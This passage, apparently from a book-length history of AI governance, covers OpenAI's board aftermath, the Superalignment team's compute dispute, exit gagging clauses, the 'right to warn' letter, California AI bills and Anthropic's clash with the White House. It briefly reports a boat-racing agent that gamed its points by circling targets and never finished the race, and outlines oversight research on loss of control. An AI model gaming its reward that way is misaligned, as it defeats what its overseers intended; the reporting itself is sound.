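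These criticisms of how the directors acted are fair, but they have little bearing on whether the directors were right to act. Altman would have heard about a slower, more open process, and Sutskever was sure Altman could have stopped it. It is also rather convenient for Altman to describe the episode as a failure of governance, because directors can't govern well on bad information, and they complained that he was giving them bad information.

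Under further questioning from OpenAI's lawyer, Altman noted that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. The bylaws worked as written, but they gave the directors control only of a legal entity. The researchers could leave, and most of the computing power belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft's 2023 investment had also given it greater rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property, so a new group at Microsoft would presumably not have had to start from nothing.

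#### Money against a safety mandate

The third reading is the most discouraging for people who hope that a company's structure will keep AI safe. In this account, four directors with a duty to humanity opposed investors, the company's wealthy partner Microsoft, and employees with shares to sell, and lost in less than a week.

The outcome supports much of this, but the directors never tested the safety mandate in public. They didn't tell employees that Altman had misinformed the board about safety reviews, so employees never had to choose between their shares and a stated danger. Some of those who signed also believed that OpenAI's collapse would leave AI in worse hands, which turned the race argument against the board. If the board had made its case, it might have kept more of the staff on its side, though it might still have lost given what Microsoft was offering.

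The directors' finances suggest that they were sincere. Toner and McCauley held no equity, gained nothing and lost their seats. Sutskever risked a stake whose value his lawyer wouldn't let him disclose. He kept it, and it has grown since he left OpenAI in 2024. What the directors lost or risked is evidence that they distrusted Altman, but only indirect evidence that they feared AI.

### The new board and the WilmerHale review

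The new board consisted of Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chairman; the economist Lawrence Summers; and D'Angelo. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats, and Altman agreed to an investigation. He had some influence over who would receive the results, since he and Microsoft executives discussed board candidates in a text thread published by GeekWire. Microsoft's Kevin Scott gave a "strong, strong no" to Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business.

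In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale had concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". That is a low bar, because conduct can justify a dismissal without requiring one. Nobody released a written report. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that many employees and executives had expected one. It also reported that Altman remembered the new directors getting oral briefings, but that a person involved disputed this. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence, but had been too far removed to judge the investigation.

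Altman rejoined the board that month, and three new directors joined with him: Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former Sony lawyer; and Fidji Simo, who ran the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Campbell told the jury that she had worried after Altman's return because the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as the old ones.

### What became of the non-profit's control

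The charity still controls OpenAI, but on different terms. The company completed its conversion to a more conventional for-profit structure in October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Schizer told the jury that the charity gave up significant value in both the conversion and the 2023 deal with Microsoft, without properly assessing what it got in return. OpenAI's lawyer answered that the charity's stake was now worth about $200 billion, and asked whether there was any part of the mission it couldn't afford. Schizer said it could have had more. The jury decided only that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict didn't settle this dispute.

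Based on the lawyer's figure, if a second dismissal cut OpenAI's value by a tenth, the charity would lose about $20 billion that it could have spent on its mission. Its directors might still decide to remove a dangerous or dishonest chief executive, but they would have to weigh that against the risk to the largest fortune any charity has had.

OpenAI's new directors may not be inclined to try to remove Altman again. Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that they are putting the company under more pressure to deliver returns to investors, and that there is "little chance of another dramatic termination".

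## The safety staff who left OpenAI in 2024 and the "right to warn" letter

Ilya Sutskever lost his seat on OpenAI's board in November 2023. He officially kept his job, which included leading the company's research on controlling superintelligence with Jan Leike, but he never went back to work. He resigned in May 2024, and Leike resigned within days. OpenAI broke up their team, and former safety staff began to describe things that the company's exit contracts had kept them from discussing.

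### The promise of 20%

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, about five weeks after Altman and Sutskever signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Leike and Sutskever wrote in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that superintelligence might arrive that decade and "could lead to the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction". They admitted that OpenAI had no way to control it, because the company's methods relied on people judging a model's answers, and people can't reliably judge the work of something much smarter than they are.

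Their four-year plan was to build an AI roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a huge amount of computing power to align more capable systems. Other AI systems would help assess work that people found too hard to check. The team would search the automated researcher for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in its internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them.

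An AI that can do alignment research can probably do other AI research too, so an AI built to make superintelligence safe might also speed up its development.

OpenAI promised the work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", which was less generous than it sounded. The share applied to what the company had secured by July 2023, so if its computing power grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2% of the new total. The promise also had no schedule. For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team. One said nobody ever explained whether the team would get 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the rest in the fourth year.

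All of Kahn's sources agreed that the team got nothing close to 20%. It had to compete in the ordinary quarterly budget, and when it asked for extra graphics processors between budgets, managers routinely refused. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those involved in the decisions. Five sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis, when the team lost Sutskever, the only member with enough influence to argue for more. Another said the team had been short from the start, which, if true, means the shortage didn't begin as punishment for Sutskever's vote to fire Altman.

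OpenAI could have refused every request for ten months and still kept a four-year promise by delivering what it had promised later, but it disbanded the team first.

In July 2024 five US senators wrote to Altman, in a letter published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), and asked whether OpenAI still planned to honour the commitment. On 1 August Altman wrote that "as we said last july" the company would give at least 20% of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access*. That isn't what OpenAI had said. It had promised the 20% for aligning superintelligence, and had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT. Altman's version would let the company count both. (It also dropped the words "secured to date", so the total might have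 been larger than in the original promise.)

### Leike's criticism and the reply

Leike explained his resignation in a series of posts on 17 May. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for computing power. His most quoted line was that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also thought OpenAI should spend far more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, on security and monitoring as well as alignment, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024).

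Altman and Greg Brockman replied the next day. They thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI's safety work had to keep improving as the stakes rose, and that it would be fine if this delayed releases. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024) called the reply damage control and noted that it contained few specifics.

In a vague reply, Altman and Brockman wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, and they wanted to learn mainly by testing the models OpenAI was currently building. Leike and Sutskever had started their team because they expected that approach to fail once models became smarter than the people testing them. LeCun and Bengio had much the same disagreement in 2019.

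Axios also repeated the complaint that doomsday scenarios flatter AI researchers by suggesting that their work could wipe out humanity. Leike may well have thought his work was important, but he could have felt that way without resigning as head of alignment at the world's best-known AI company.

OpenAI reassigned the team's remaining 25 or so members. At the end of May it set up a safety and security committee led by directors including Altman, which raised concerns that the company was policing itself. In August OpenAI added Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who works on AI security, to its board.

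That month, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, estimated that the company had gone from about 30 people working on AGI safety to about 16. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that the departures weren't coordinated and that people were "sort of individually giving up". He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about the risks of AGI, and said the communications and lobbying departments had growing influence over what was published. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and welcomed rigorous debate. Kokotajlo said he couldn't speak for everyone who had left, and researchers change jobs for many reasons. Still, losing nearly half of a specialised group in a few months is a lot, and *Anthropic researcher resigns* (Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers were still resigning in public in 2026.

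### What departing employees had to sign

Few people had left OpenAI and criticised it before then, partly because of how the company handled departures:

1. Employees earned part of their pay as equity, in the form of units. Once units have vested, they normally belong to the employee.
2. An employee who resigned received a separation letter. To keep any vested units, the employee had to sign "a release of claims agreement within 60 days", in wording that Hasnain quotes from Vox.
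3. The exit agreement forbade the employee to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their life. It also forbade them to acknowledge that the restriction existed.
4. An employee who refused to sign, or who signed and later criticised the company, could lose all of their vested units.

In their letter, the senators also worried that OpenAI could punish critics by excluding them from the private sales in which staff sold their equity.

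Companies often offer departing staff extra money in return for silence, and those who refuse lose only that money. But OpenAI threatened to take back pay that people had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that this was "egregious and unusual", according to Business Insider.

The agreements also made it hard for outsiders to judge the company. OpenAI's former employees had the same reason to keep quiet whether or not they had serious complaints, and they could not say what that reason was. Before May 2024, an outsider could reasonably have taken their silence as a sign that they had little to complain about.

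### Kokotajlo's refusal

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 as a governance researcher to forecast AI progress. In his previous job, at an AI safety organisation, he had predicted that AGI would arrive around 2050. By mid-2024 he put the chance of AGI by 2027 at 50% and his p(doom) at 70%, according to a New York Times story by Kevin Roose that the NZ Herald republished.

Kokotajlo told Altman in 2023 that the company should "pivot to safety". By his account, Altman agreed but little changed. Kokotajlo also thought that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board rarely slowed anything down. His example was a 2022 test of Microsoft's Bing search engine in India, which some OpenAI staff believed used an early version of GPT-4. He said he was told that Microsoft hadn't got the board's approval. Microsoft replied that the Indian tests hadn't used any OpenAI model. Helen Toner's later testimony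 about an unapproved release of GPT-4 partly supports Kokotajlo's account.

Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He wrote to his team that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human level, and that "the world isn't ready, and we aren't ready."

He then refused to sign the exit agreement, putting his vested equity at risk. It was worth about $1.7 million according to the Times, or about $2 million according to TIME, and he estimated that it made up at least 85% of his family's net worth. He hadn't yet decided what he wanted to say about OpenAI, but he wanted to be free to speak within the confidentiality rules he had accepted when he joined.

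Kokotajlo's refusal is among the best evidence of sincerity from any of these companies, because he expected to lose a definite sum and had no offer of anything in return. It doesn't show that his estimate of a 70% chance of catastrophe was correct. Someone who expects a catastrophe, quite possibly soon, may have less use for savings than most people, but that would explain his refusal only if he believed his own forecast.

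### How the terms became public

Vox revealed the terms on 17 May, the day Leike posted his criticism. Altman apologised the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have", as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*.

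Five days after its first story, Vox published documents that made this harder to believe. In April 2023 Altman had signed the papers that set up the holding company for OpenAI's equity and gave the company sweeping powers over that equity. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, had signed the separation letter with the 60-day deadline. Kwon told staff that the provision had existed since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month before. Kokotajlo refused to sign around that time, so his refusal may have drawn their attention to it.

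The signature doesn't prove that Altman knew, because chief executives often sign documents they haven't read. But Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that Altman had "directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the company's practices, according to Fortune (2025). Markov made the accusation in a declaration filed in Musk's lawsuit in 2025, along with a brief from 12 former employees. He now works for Anthropic, so he isn't a disinterested witness. Still, Altman's apology does resemble the answers that OpenAI's directors had complained about six months earlier, which were reassuring but proved hard to reconcile with the documents.

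OpenAI gave way on 23 May, telling former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore apparently kept his. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company also removed the non-disparagement clause from its exit papers and released former staff from it, "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Anthropic's founders had signed a mutual agreement when they left, so the exception presumably covered them. Kwon apologised for the distress the company had caused to "great people who have worked hard for us".

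### The "right to warn" letter

On 4 June, less than two weeks later, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. Kokotajlo, who helped to organise the letter, said the current employees feared retaliation. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who had also worked at Anthropic, was the only current employee who gave his name. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, but Sutskever and Leike didn't sign it.

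The signatories described risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control "potentially resulting in human extinction". They argued that companies know things about their models that they have little obligation to tell governments and none to tell the public. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. The letter asked companies to commit to four principles:

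1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risk, or take away vested pay because of such criticism.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with the right expertise.
3. They would let staff raise concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
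4. They would not retaliate against staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed.

Existing law offered little help because whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", and governments hadn't yet regulated many of the risks that worried the signatories. For example, a tester might find that a new model could help a novice make a dangerous virus, and managers might decide to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, a tester who reveals the danger could have less legal protection than an employee who reports tax fraud.

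OpenAI had largely accepted the first principle before the letter came out. It responded to the second by pointing to its existing anonymous integrity hotline. But the signatories wanted a way to reach people outside the company, which a company hotline doesn't provide.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept. The signatories agreed that staff should use an anonymous process first once an adequate one existed, but wanted them to be free to raise concerns publicly until then. They didn't explain who would decide whether a process was adequate. An employee with a grudge could claim that almost any secret about a powerful model was related to risk. If the company decides, it can call any process adequate and any leak unjustified. An outside body could decide, but none existed in 2024.

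The headline of Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* pointed to another weakness: the letter didn't reveal any particular danger. But its signers were asking for permission to speak, so they could hardly be expected to have done so already, and the former employees did describe some incidents to reporters, such as the test in India. William Saunders, who had left OpenAI that February, said he hadn't signed up for an attitude of putting things out into the world and fixing them afterwards.

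Critics could easily attribute the letter to effective altruism, because some of the former employees had ties to that movement. Goldman reports that the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li agreed with Ng and LeCun that the AI safety community exaggerated the threat to humanity. The case for the letter's four principles doesn't depend on how likely anyone thinks an AI catastrophe is. Even if Li, Ng and LeCun are right and the signatories were naive about AI, a company with harmless models loses little by letting its staff say what worries them.

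### Why OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner

On the day the letter came out, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of the Superalignment team in his early twenties, gave his account of why OpenAI had fired him in April. The company fired another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, at the same time. Woo and Palazzolo, who broke the story in The Information, reported that the two were fired for allegedly leaking information, though it wasn't clear what they were accused of leaking.

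Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* summarises the longer account that Aschenbrenner gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In 2023, Aschenbrenner wrote a memo calling OpenAI's security "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign spies from stealing its models or its main technical secrets. After a serious security incident at the company a few weeks later, he sent the memo to some of the directors. The human resources department gave him a formal warning for doing so.

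Months afterwards, OpenAI accused him of sharing a document containing sensitive information with outside researchers. He said that sharing such documents was normal at the time and that he had removed the sensitive parts. A lawyer questioned him about his views on AGI, his team's loyalty to the company, and what he did during the board crisis. He was one of the few employees who hadn't signed the letter calling for Altman's return.

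The two explanations could both be true. Aschenbrenner said that the shared document started the process, and that the company told him the memo was the reason "this is a firing and not a warning". That would still be bad for OpenAI, since it would mean that telling directors about a security problem counted against him. Kokotajlo and Saunders later wrote that the company had fired a colleague partly for raising such concerns.

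Aschenbrenner said the sensitive material was a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028, which he said was public knowledge. OpenAI's Superalignment announcement partly supports this. It had set a goal of solving alignment by mid-2027, though that isn't quite the same as expecting AGI by then. The rest of his account depends on his word. OpenAI didn't answer Transformer's questions, and more than a week later Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI #8* that it still hadn't responded and that the public had heard only one side.

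Two months after losing his job, Aschenbrenner published a long essay on the future of AI. It went viral, and he made it the investment thesis of a hedge fund that had reached $1.5 billion by October 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The fund makes his later predictions easier to read as strategic, but it has less bearing on the memo, which he wrote when it could only annoy his employer. The memo was about theft by foreign governments, so it shows that he worried about who would control powerful AI, but it is weaker evidence of whether he feared that nobody would.

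### SB 1047 as a test of leaders and staff

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for legislators, opened with a long quotation from the "right to warn" letter. Senator Scott Wiener's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to assess the models' risks, adopt reasonable safeguards and submit to outside audits. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and given legal protection to employees who reported such a risk to the state's attorney general.

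The bill was a better test of conviction than the extinction statement, because its supporters were asking for a law that might bind their own companies.

| Company | Leaders' position | Current employees who signed a letter backing the bill |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed | 15 |
| Google | Opposed | 19, at Google DeepMind |
| Meta | Opposed | 3 |
| Anthropic | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs, without formal support | Several, including the co-founder Chris Olah |
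| xAI | Musk in favour | At least one, the head of legal, Rob Keele |

In OpenAI's letter opposing the bill, Kwon argued that chemical, biological and nuclear risks were matters of national security, which the federal government was better equipped to handle (OpenAI, 2024). He warned of a "patchwork of state laws" and said the bill might drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. He said OpenAI supported the aim of developing frontier models safely, and he didn't argue that the dangers were imaginary. He didn't mention the bill's whistleblower protections.

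Some of this was reasonable. Fifty different state laws would be a nuisance, and a federal agency probably does know more about nuclear weapons than a Californian one. But Congress wasn't close to passing a binding law. Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024), in *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, replied the next day that congressional leaders had explicitly said they wouldn't pass one. They added that the bill mostly required things OpenAI had already promised voluntarily, and that the company had similarly threatened to leave Europe over the AI Act and then stayed. They were "disappointed but not surprised". Kokotajlo told Goldman that the opposition was "in some sense" a betrayal of the plan as of 2022, when people in the industry intended their voluntary commitments to become a template for legislation.

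Anthropic negotiated over the bill, and according to Fortune (2024), its requests led to amendments under which a company would face punishment only if its model harmed the public. Anthropic then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that it was "not certain of this", as quoted in the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Saunders and Kokotajlo praised the company for engaging with the bill but disagreed with some of its changes. Penalties after the harm can work quite well for most products, because the prospect of a lawsuit makes companies careful, but they work less well when a company fears human extinction, because nobody would be left to sue.

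Musk called his support a "tough call" but said California should regulate AI like any other technology that puts the public at risk. Unlike the pause he had asked for in 2023, this law could apply to his own company's model, xAI's Grok. He had just sued OpenAI and may also have enjoyed supporting something it opposed, but the position fits what he had been saying about AI for ten years.

Current and former employees of AI companies published a letter supporting California's AI bill on 9 September 2024, while it awaited Governor Gavin Newsom's decision. They wrote that "the most powerful AI models may soon pose severe risks", including biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure, and that companies could feasibly test for these risks. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) counted around 120 signatories, including Leike and Hinton. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel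 Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counted 113, including 37 who worked for companies that opposed the bill.

Signing took some courage, but OpenAI's 15 signatories were fewer than 2% of its staff, which had numbered 770 at the time of the board crisis and had grown since. Kokotajlo thought about the same number of AGI safety researchers were left at the company, though nobody has shown that they were the same people. Others no doubt agreed but kept quiet, since contradicting an employer in public is riskier than signing a letter asking for the boss back. Even so, the split over SB 1047 looks more like a disagreement between leaders and a worried minority than between leaders and staff in general.

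### The veto and the law of 2025

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. The technology companies and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, had opposed it. In his veto message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur", but he did not agree that this bill was the right way to protect the public. He wanted rules based on better evidence and asked a group of experts to develop them.

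Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, thought the fear of extinction exaggerated. Yet the group's report called for "strong whistleblower protections" and for companies to disclose more about their safety practices, as the advocacy group Encode (2025) pointed out in a letter supporting Wiener's next bill, SB 53. The bill dropped the audits and the ban on releasing dangerous models, and required large developers to publish safety protocols and follow them. In August 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate federal and European rules, a much milder objection than it had made a year before. Newsom signed SB 53 that September.

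The law partly meets the signatories' requests. A developer may not punish employees responsible for managing serious safety risks if they tell the attorney general, federal authorities or their managers about a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The danger needn't involve a crime, which closes the gap the signatories complained about in 2024. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally.

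These provisions do not give employees a right to warn the public, however. They would not protect an employee who posted criticism on social media, as Leike did. They also cover only people whose job is to deal with the risks, so a forecaster like Kokotajlo might not qualify.

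## Anthropic's dispute with the White House and Nvidia, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic had supported SB 53, and within weeks of Newsom signing it, the White House's AI adviser accused the company of using fear to capture its own regulators. Critics had made a similar accusation against several companies in 2023, but this one came from a government official and was aimed at Anthropic alone. Anthropic's policy requests were also specific enough for outsiders to check the accusation.

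### Clark's speech and Sacks's accusation

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of policy, started the dispute with a speech in Berkeley, which he published on 13 October 2025 as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). He compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light to check on a frightening shape. The child finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark said that people who look closely at AI find "a real and mysterious creature".

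His reasons were that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, and that bigger systems keep showing abilities nobody planned. He also said that Anthropic's newest model had shown more signs in tests of knowing that it was an AI tool, and that AI had begun to write some of the code for its successors.

Clark's best example came from December 2016, when he and Dario Amodei both worked at OpenAI and wrote about an agent they had trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent got points for hitting targets, so it kept circling the same few, repeatedly catching fire, and never finished the race. Amodei said he loved the boat because it "explains the safety problem". Clark and Amodei had this fear more than four years before they co-founded Anthropic, whatever use the company makes of it now.

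David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's "AI czar", replied on X the next day that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also called the company "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy", which he said was hurting start-ups. According to The Decoder, Clark found this "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration about so much.

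Clark did say one thing in the speech that fits Sacks's theory, which was that a public crisis "gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". But he went on to ask for fairly mild measures. He wanted the public to force AI companies, including his own, to share data on jobs, monitor their products' effects on mental health and publish details about misaligned systems.

Amodei responded in a statement a week after Sacks's post, according to Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025). He listed Anthropic's work for the government, including a $200 million defence agreement, and praised Vice President JD Vance's comments on AI. He said the company had disagreed with the administration's allies over one proposal, a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate had rejected by 99 votes to 1.

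That vote weakens the claim that Anthropic was "principally responsible" for state regulation. So does SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024 with only lukewarm support from the company.

Amodei hardly mentioned catastrophe in his statement, although it was drawing wide attention. Altman had done much the same before the Senate. This suggests that fear may not have been Amodei's strategy, but a less generous explanation is that he was telling a Republican administration what it wanted to hear.

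Reid Hoffman quickly defended Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). The Bloomberg columnist Lee thought the company was in trouble with the White House because of its principles (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*).

### Does Amodei trust only himself?

Jensen Huang of Nvidia had made a similar criticism before Sacks. In Paris in June 2025, a reporter asked him about Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. Huang said he disagreed with "almost everything" Amodei says. He said Amodei thinks "AI is so scary that only they should do it", so expensive that nobody else should, and so powerful that everyone will lose their jobs (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything*). Huang thought that anyone who wants AI to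 be safe should build it openly: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe."

In a podcast interview that July, Amodei called the claim that he trusts only himself "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard." *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Amodei was also angry at being called a doomer. His father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to about 95% within a few years, and he said this had taught him how urgent the benefits of technology are.

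Huang didn't quote anything Amodei had said, and Amodei would have little reason to ask for rules that let others build AI if he wanted to be the only one building it. But Amodei came close to a weaker version of the claim in the same interview. He said safety work fails at a company whose leaders aren't sincere, and that people who work for such leaders are "just contributing to something bad". He had left OpenAI for that reason. He evidently thinks some of Anthropic's competitors can't build AI safely, though he may not think Anthropic is the only company that can.

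Nvidia replied by accusing Amodei of "lobbying for regulatory capture against open source". He considered open source a "red herring", because publishing a language model doesn't make its workings easier to understand. That only partly answers Huang's point about safety, because outsiders can run far more tests on a model they have downloaded, even if they can't read it like ordinary software.

### What each party had to sell

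Anthropic wanted the government to stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, and in March 2025 it asked the White House for tighter export controls, according to Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*. After the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia export advanced chips, Amodei said in January 2026 that this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

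The journalist Derek Thompson asked Clark why American law should let private companies build AI when it doesn't let them build nuclear weapons. Clark replied that AI is like a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once, and that society has to decide how to govern such factories. His answer explains why a ban would also block useful products, but not why a company should own the factory.

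Anthropic sells access to models. By the time Amodei answered Sacks, its annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. Export controls cost it little and weaken its Chinese competitors. But it also refuses to sell its services to companies under Chinese control, which Amodei said meant giving up significant short-term revenue.

Sacks came from venture capital, which profits from start-ups, and he served a president who wanted America to beat China. All three men had a stake in the dispute, so their requests are better evidence than their comments about each other.

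### Who would bear the cost of Anthropic's rules

SB 53 is nearly the opposite of what a company would want if it were trying to capture its regulator. Such a company would want rules with high fixed costs and no exemption for small competitors. By Amodei's account, SB 53 requires only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols, and Anthropic proposed an early version of the exemption for smaller developers. Start-ups are also among Anthropic's most important customers.

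The expense would be small even for a start-up that outgrew the exemption. If publishing and following a protocol cost $2 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 0.4% of the start-up's revenue at the threshold. Anthropic was far above the threshold and had to comply. It had less to change than most companies because it had been publishing such a policy since 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had similar documents, so the law didn't give Anthropic much of an advantage over them either.

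Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic also helped to pass a bill in Illinois and New York's RAISE Act, another transparency law aimed at large developers. Sacks complained about a regulatory frenzy. Complying with several state laws does cost more than complying with one, but that is an argument for a federal law, which Amodei also wanted.

The exemption is harder to explain if Anthropic was sincere. A model's danger does not depend on its owner's sales, and a laboratory with rich investors and no products could train a very powerful model. Anthropic presumably accepted this gap to get a law passed.

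Amodei asked for much more in 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, online by that June, he wrote that transparency had been the right policy while nobody knew what form the risks would take. Then Anthropic's Mythos Preview turned out to be so good at hacking that he considered the danger proven. He now wanted regulation like that of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft:

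1. A qualified third party would test every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power.
2. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.
3. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, but only because of those four risks, and with safeguards against political favouritism.
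4. Developers would have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly.

| What Anthropic supported | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety protocols (SB 53) | Has to comply, but already published one | The same for large rivals; small developers are exempt |
| Tighter chip export controls | Little direct cost, and weaker Chinese competitors | Nvidia loses sales; Chinese developers lose chips |
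| Tests, and a government veto on releases | Could delay or lose its best products | The same for other frontier companies; harder for newcomers and open models |
| A crackdown on training models with rivals' outputs | Protects its models from imitators | Cheaper developers lose a shortcut |

Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is more plausible against the mandatory tests proposed in 2026 than against anything Anthropic had backed when he made it. Like the licences Altman proposed in 2023, the tests would burden newcomers and open models most. According to Capital Brief, Amodei denied wanting to ban open models and said that all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed", should go through the same tests. Those tests would still be harder on open developers, who cannot recall a model to fix it after release.

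When Anthropic's draft of a federal bill became public in October 2026, Sacks objected that it would classify any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier. He estimated that the leading models were trained with about 10²⁷, a hundred times as many, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

He had a point. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours and cost $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. At the same rate, 10²⁷ operations cost $1.4 billion. The cost of a 10²⁵-operation run will also fall as chips improve, so a fixed threshold would cover more companies every year.

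But Sacks also wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", as quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). This objection is much narrower than the charge of fear-mongering, and Congress could address it by raising the threshold at which the bill applies to a company.

Columnists kept making the broader argument. Doescher (2026), in *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top*, argued that Anthropic needed AI to remain an oligopoly unless its revenue kept growing at an extraordinary rate. Even if that is true, it doesn't show whether Amodei believed in the danger.

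Amodei's comparisons are also convenient. He likened Nvidia's exports to nuclear weapons but his own products to aircraft, which companies may build and sell. He could reply that the first comparison is about which governments get powerful AI and the second is about accidents. He also wrote that AI might soon become more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter control, though he didn't propose such control for now.

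### Money for candidates

In his speech, Clark complained that some people were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is just a tool. He named nobody, but that August the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had helped launch Leading the Future, a political committee with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Brad Carson, a former congressman who helps run the campaign for safeguards, later commented on a draft of Amodei's aviation essay.

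Anthropic's donation doesn't reveal its motive, because a company might spend $20 million either to prevent a catastrophe or to get rules that suit it. Brockman's donation to the opposing side is better evidence, because OpenAI's president would be expected to side with Anthropic if strict safety rules protected the largest AI companies from competition. A critic can answer that the rules would suit Anthropic in particular, since it sells itself as the safe choice. But that accuses Anthropic of wanting to compete on safety, which is much less serious than forming a cartel.

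### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei gave his fullest account of the danger in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay of about 20,000 words published on 26 January 2026. He asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses" suddenly appearing around 2027, with 50 million people all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He wrote that a national security adviser would worry about what the country wanted, who might misuse it or use it to seize power, and how it would affect the economy and society.

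According to Axios, Amodei was most worried about biological attacks, which he thought could kill millions. He also listed AI companies as a risk, since they could use their products to brainwash their customers. He feared that AI was so lucrative that civilisation would struggle to restrain it at all.

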